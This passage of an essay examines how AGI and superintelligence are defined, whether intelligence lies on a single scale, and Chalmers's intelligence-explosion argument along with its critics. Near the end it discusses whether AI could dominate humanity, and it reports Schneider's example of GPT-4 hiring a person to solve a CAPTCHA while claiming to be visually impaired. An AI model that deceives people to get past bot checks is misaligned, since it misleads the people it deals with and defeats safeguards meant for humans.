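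The numbers are only illustrations, but writing them down would reveal disagreements while they were still easy to resolve. The document should also specify whether the test covers a model alone or a complete system with its tools. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the complete system because that is what people use, but they acknowledge that better software will then make the same model look more intelligent. They also recommend private tasks and independent checks, which would make it harder to train a model for the test.

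A law triggered by a list of five dangerous abilities may miss a sixth that nobody foresaw, whereas a vague term such as AGI might cover it. Legislators could reduce this risk by letting a named body add to the list. They could also keep the word AGI as a label for the list, as long as a court could tell from the law's text which tests a system has to pass and who runs them.

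## Does superintelligence require a single scale or a humanlike stage?

Forecasters often treat AGI as a stage that AI must reach before superintelligence. In what Schneider calls the Standard View, engineers build an AGI, it improves itself, its successors do the same, and superintelligence soon follows. Schneider agrees that people may get only one chance to control a superintelligence and that failure could be catastrophic, but denies that AGI has to come first.

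### Savant systems and strict AGI

Schneider's argument has four steps:

1. The leading chatbots already have general intelligence in one ordinary sense. They combine information from many topics and from text, images and speech, and they can accomplish complex goals. Dogs and octopuses are general intelligences in the same sense.
2. These chatbots are **savant systems**, which far exceed people in some abilities and fall well short in others. They can write a ten-page paper in seconds, but they also make up facts and tend to agree with whatever the user already believes.
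3. A **strict AGI** would behave on cognitive tasks just as a normal human does. To turn a chatbot into one, developers would have to repair its weaknesses and also remove its strengths, and they have no reason to remove its strengths.
4. A savant system that lost its weaknesses and kept its strengths could therefore become superintelligent without ever being a strict AGI.

Schneider uses **hyperintelligence** to cover both savant systems and superintelligence, and concludes that hyperintelligence is already here. This claim is more modest than it sounds, since a chatbot with broad abilities, a few superhuman skills and some serious weaknesses counts as hyperintelligent.

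Chilson and Schwitzgebel adopt the category but have doubts about its name. The name alludes to savant syndrome, in which someone with a cognitive or developmental disability has an extraordinary skill. Many autistic people dislike the label because others have so often used it to stereotype them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer to say that such people have a less familiar pattern of skills.

Step 3 needs a qualification, because a system can hide a strength without losing it. In the 2025 study mentioned earlier, judges identified GPT-4.5 as human more often than they did real people, even though it still had its superhuman range of knowledge. A very capable AI might be able to act like a normal human on request. But it wouldn't need to do this to become superintelligent, so Schneider's conclusion still follows.

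A more serious limitation is that many people don't define AGI so strictly. Genewein and colleagues mean a system at about the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and extra strengths don't disqualify it. To see whether AI must reach AGI in this looser sense, suppose that an AI improves at three abilities on this invented timetable:

| Ability | Reaches human level | Greatly exceeds human level |
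|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Year 2 | Year 4 |
| Programming | Year 3 | Year 6 |
| Reading maps | Year 9 | Year 10 |

This AI never resembles a human, because its mathematics and programming are far beyond ours for years before it can read a map as well as a person. But it reaches human level on most of the list in year 3 and on all of it in year 9, before it becomes superintelligent in year 10. Any AI that improves gradually has to reach both points before superintelligence, because an ability can't greatly exceed the human level without first equalling it.

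Schneider's warning about safety holds under either definition. People who delay precautions until a machine resembles a human will never take them, and waiting for a machine with no weaknesses would give them only a year's notice. Programming ability alone would have justified precautions by year 3, because a system that outperforms people at writing software can do a lot of damage even if it can't read a map.

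### Does AI have to pass through human level?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel grant that, on a single scale, AI would have to pass an overall human level. To reach that level, its strengths would only have to make up for its weaknesses. In the example, the AI's average might equal a person's in year 5, when it is superb at mathematics and hopeless with maps, without anything special happening that year.

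Even this concession assumes that AI moves up the scale without jumps. Developers release one model at a time, so if one model is slightly below human level and the next is well above it, the public never sees a model at human level. The newer model might have been at that level during training, perhaps for only a few days.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argues that self-improvement need not start at human level. A system far below us overall could begin the process, as long as it could design a better system. He adds that humans are the clearest example of something with that ability, and that less intelligent systems might not have it.

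Copying a human brain into software is the one obvious route to superintelligence that includes a humanlike stage. Chalmers doubts that copying alone would lead beyond human-level intelligence, because after a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent.

### Is "smarter than humans" meaningless?

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kevin Kelly (2017) rejected the idea of a superhuman AI, arguing that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. He challenged readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel. We have no evidence for any such ranking, and squirrels can remember where they put several thousand acorns, which people can't. Kelly expected AI to exceed us in many dimensions too, but predicted that "no one entity will do all we do better".

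That prediction undermines the claim that the phrase is meaningless. If a machine did everything better than we do, it would be smarter than us in a clear sense. Princeton CITP made this reply with its baseball example, and added that superintelligence could exist even if all five of Kelly's main claims were true, because it would only have to outperform us. A reader of that post objected that we know which skills make a good centre fielder, but not which ones make up intelligence. The objection is fair, so anyone who calls a machine smarter than humans has to say what it is better at.

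*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017) parodied this type of argument about three weeks before Kelly's essay appeared. The paper, dated 1 April, claims to prove that machines can never be larger than humans. It argues that largeness could mean height, weight, volume or even "the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height", so any machine will be larger than people on some measures and smaller on others. It concedes that lamp posts already exceed human size "in narrow dimensions".

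The parody works because a container ship is larger than a person by any measure anyone would use. Other comparisons are unclear. A solid lamp post 8 metres tall and 10 centimetres thick has a volume of about 0.06 cubic metres, close to that of a human body, so there may be no answer to which is larger. But some comparisons of size are clear even though there are many ways to measure it, and the same is true of intelligence.

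The parody doesn't show that a superintelligence would be as easy to build as a large machine. Doubling every length in a design makes the machine larger on every reasonable measure. Kelly thinks minds are different because engineers always face trade-offs, so a mind that does everything can't do each thing as well as a specialist.

This is a good argument against a general AI that beats every specialised AI, but superintelligence only has to beat people. Suppose a human mind has 100 units of some resource, such as computing power, and spreads them evenly over ten skills, giving each 10. A machine with 2,000 units can give each skill 200. It will lose at chess to a machine that puts all 2,000 units into that game, but it has more for each skill than a person would have by putting all 100 units into that skill.

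Kelly also argued from history that after 200 years of industry, physical machines as a class can beat people at running, lifting and precision cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at everything. This is weaker evidence about software, because programs are easier to combine than physical machines. A developer can put hundreds of programs behind one interface and have another program send each job to the right one. Schneider expects AI agents to combine several models in roughly this way. Such a collection might outperform people at every mental task even if no single part could. Kelly could reply that choosing the right program for an unfamiliar job is itself a difficult general skill.

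Kelly admitted that he could be wrong and that someone might discover a universal measure of intelligence. His prediction that AI would be strange and uneven has held up better than his claim that comparisons with humans are meaningless.

### Near-dominance

Few people doubt that humans are smarter than squirrels, even though squirrels are better at remembering acorns. The usual definitions of superintelligence allow for similar exceptions. Bostrom's 2014 definition covers "virtually all domains of interest", and his earlier essay *How Long Before Superintelligence?* covers "practically every field", including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. Genewein and colleagues require a system to exceed large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks.

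All of these definitions describe **near-dominance**, which means being better on all but a few dimensions. Near-dominance doesn't require a single scale. Suppose a system beats people by 30 points in 95 of 100 domains and loses by 60 points in the other five. People have the higher weighted average only if those five domains have more than a third of the total weight, so two evaluators could disagree a great deal about the weights and still agree that the system is ahead.

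Near-dominance doesn't imply a single scale, either. On a single scale, if system A ranks above B and B ranks above C, A must rank above C. But if near-dominance means winning in at least 95 of 100 domains, A could near-dominate B and B could near-dominate C while A beats C in only 90.

A definition of superintelligence has to allow some exceptions. Yudkowsky points out in *Superintelligent* that no machine can beat a sensible human at noughts and crosses, because perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. He therefore requires that, in every cognitive domain, a superintelligence be either far better than all humans or impossible to improve on.

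Someone still has to list the domains and decide how many exceptions are too many. If five exceptions are acceptable, splitting one of them into ten narrower domains could change whether a system counts as superintelligent. If one exception were moral judgement, many people would refuse to treat it as one domain among a hundred.

"Greatly exceeds" also needs a meaning within each domain. Genewein and colleagues' comparison with groups of experts provides one that needs no units, because a system either beats the experts or doesn't. Chalmers instead suggests that a superintelligence should be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Comparing those two distances requires something like an interval scale.

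Bostrom thought that superintelligence could take more than one form. *Superintelligence 5*, another part of the reading guide to his book, describes three. A speed superintelligence does what people do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and a quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice. Each is best at different tasks, but Bostrom thought that any of them could eventually lead to the others, so they could all accomplish the same things indirectly.

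### An intelligence explosion without intelligence

The classic argument for an intelligence explosion seems to need a single scale, because each machine designs another that is more intelligent than itself. Chalmers's first version assumes such a scale, but he also wrote one for people who doubt that intelligence is a single thing. It uses three quantities:

- **G** is a system's level of some particular capacity, such as programming ability.
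- **G′** is the highest level of G that the system could give to a system it builds.
- **H** is the system's level of another capacity that we care about, such as the ability to do science.

The argument has two premises:

1. G is self-amplifying. People can build a system with more G than they have. From then on, if one system has 10% more G than another, it also has at least 10% more G′.
2. G and H are correlated in the systems that result, in the sense that a high enough G guarantees any given level of H.

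G and H will therefore both rise far above human levels unless something stops the process, such as a disaster, a shortage of resources or a decision not to build the next system. If each generation has 10% more G than the last, G reaches 100 times its starting value after 49 generations. If H becomes superhuman when G reaches 1,000 times its starting value, that takes 73 generations.

This is an effective reply to the objection that an intelligence explosion makes no sense without a single scale of intelligence. Programming ability could explode even if nobody could say whether the resulting systems were more intelligent than a lawyer. But the argument relies on ratios, so it needs a measure of programming ability on which "10% more" means something. Chalmers acknowledges that the same kind of argument would almost certainly fail with a different measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. A useful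 measure would have to correspond to something people care about.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's account mainly challenges the second premise. If abilities are many and only loosely connected, an explosion in programming ability might outpace improvement in most of the others. Chalmers mentions that programming ability might not correlate with the ability to solve scientific or social problems, wage war or make peace. He calls these **correlation obstacles** and considers it an open question how strongly the relevant capacities correlate.

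He replies that the correlation only has to hold in some type of system that we could build, not in all possible minds. He also argues that G only needs to correlate with the ability to create systems that have H, not with H itself. For example, a brilliant programmer with no talent for chemistry could still write a program that is good at chemistry.

The second reply affects how we should interpret the benchmark results discussed earlier. Language models' scores on different tests rise together, but perhaps only because companies work on all the skills at once. If so, we shouldn't expect an AI that improves its programming to get better at chemistry automatically. But it might also work on chemistry deliberately, as the companies do now. Whether H explodes would then depend on what the AI or the people in charge of it choose to improve.

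A multidimensional account can also challenge the first premise, because designing better AI may take several abilities and may depend on more than ability. Kelly argued that inventing smarter minds takes experiments, data, and trial and error as well as thinking. If thinking takes 80% of the time needed to build a better AI, and experiments that nobody can speed up take the other 20%, an AI that thinks 100 times faster would make the whole process only 4.8 times faster. Even infinitely fast thinking would make it only five times faster. The process could still lead to far more capable AI, but much more slowly than the AI's speed of thought would suggest.

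Some objections would apply even if intelligence were one-dimensional. Chalmers considers the possibility that a 10% improvement leads to a 5% improvement in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, in which case the total gain would never exceed about 21%. The philosopher David Thorstad argues more broadly, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, that the growth assumptions lack adequate support and that Chalmers and Bostrom fail to overcome the case for scepticism.

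*The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers's response to his critics, describes a parody that a teacher suggested to him. A superteacher is someone we teach to surpass all existing teachers. Training teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this, probably because a teacher who is 10% better doesn't produce pupils who are 10% better teachers, and because human brains limit how much anyone can learn. Defenders of the intelligence explosion therefore need evidence that designing AI is different. Chalmers thinks his argument may depend largely on this question, and was disappointed that none of his commentators focused on it.

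### Will people keep some advantages?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect hyperintelligence, and think it is much more likely than an AI that outperforms people at virtually all intellectual tasks. They argue that people will probably remain better at some things as long as AI has a different architecture from ours. Schneider suggests that AI might continue to reason poorly about consciousness, emotions or morality, but thinks better-designed systems could become superintelligent.

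The difference in architecture between AI and the human brain is only weak evidence that people will stay ahead at anything. It gives us a reason to expect different mistakes, but an electronic calculator works on different principles from a slide rule and still multiplies more accurately every time. If AI and people are at roughly similar levels, their different designs will probably leave each ahead at something, but if AI improves enough, even its weakest abilities may be better than ours.

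*Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts much of the multidimensional account, including that intelligence isn't a single quantity, that progress can plateau, and that more intelligence doesn't always bring more power. But it argues that there is no reason for AI to get stuck near human level, since brains have limits that machines don't. Humans far surpassed chimpanzees even though intelligence isn't one-dimensional, and AI could likewise far surpass humans. This comparison shows that such a gap is possible but doesn't show that it is likely.

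Others think that a few remaining human advantages wouldn't protect us. Daniel Reeves argues in AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* that chimpanzees may be smarter than humans in very specific ways, but that this no longer matters. Humans can irrigate deserts, eradicate diseases and drive a car on the Moon, and chimpanzees survive because humans let them. Reeves wrote the post after a debate with the philosopher Kenny Easwaran in which the two largely came to agree. Reeves now thinks it mostly doesn't matter whether AI leaps past the whole human range or passes it gradually, though gradual progress might give people more chances to intervene.

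A comment below the post, apparently by Easwaran, describes their remaining disagreement. It argues that however skilled AI systems become, they will still do some things that look incredibly dumb to us and are bad for the systems themselves. They will learn to avoid their weak areas, as people turn on the light when they enter a dark room, but a system that attempts something really big will get stuck on tasks it is very bad at. He thinks the danger to humanity remains, but that it will probably look weirder than a machine that smoothly solves every problem.

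Reeves is right that a weakness matters less if the system can get around it. Schneider gives the example of GPT-4, which hired a person to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots) and claimed to be visually impaired. A system with money and internet access may be able to pay people to do many of the things it can't.

A weakness matters much more when an opponent can exploit it. Squirrels are better than humans at remembering where acorns are, but this gives them no power over us because they can't make a conflict depend on that skill. People, however, learned to beat superhuman Go programs by steering games towards ring-shaped positions that the programs evaluate incorrectly. Whether human advantages would limit a powerful AI therefore depends on whether people could find its weaknesses and create situations where those weaknesses matter.

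Researchers could find out whether the gaps are closing by drawing a new random sample of mental tasks from people's work and daily lives each year and recording the share at which people still beat the best AI. They shouldn't test only the tasks at which people are ahead today, because the number of human wins on such a list can only fall. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's prediction would look wrong if the share approached zero in every area, and would probably be right if it levelled off in some areas while AI kept improving elsewhere.

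A different test could show whether the remaining gaps limit what AI can do. Researchers could give AI systems long projects in a simulated economy, let them hire help, and tell a team of human opponents about the systems' known weaknesses. The results would support Reeves if the systems usually succeeded anyway, or Easwaran if most failures came from those weaknesses.

Researchers could also test Chalmers's correlation premise on a small scale by asking an AI to improve another model's programming ability, then checking whether the model had also become better at chemistry or negotiation. If it had, those abilities would seem to improve along with programming. If they improved only when the AI worked on them directly, an explosion in programming ability could still spread to other abilities, but the AI would have to develop each one separately.
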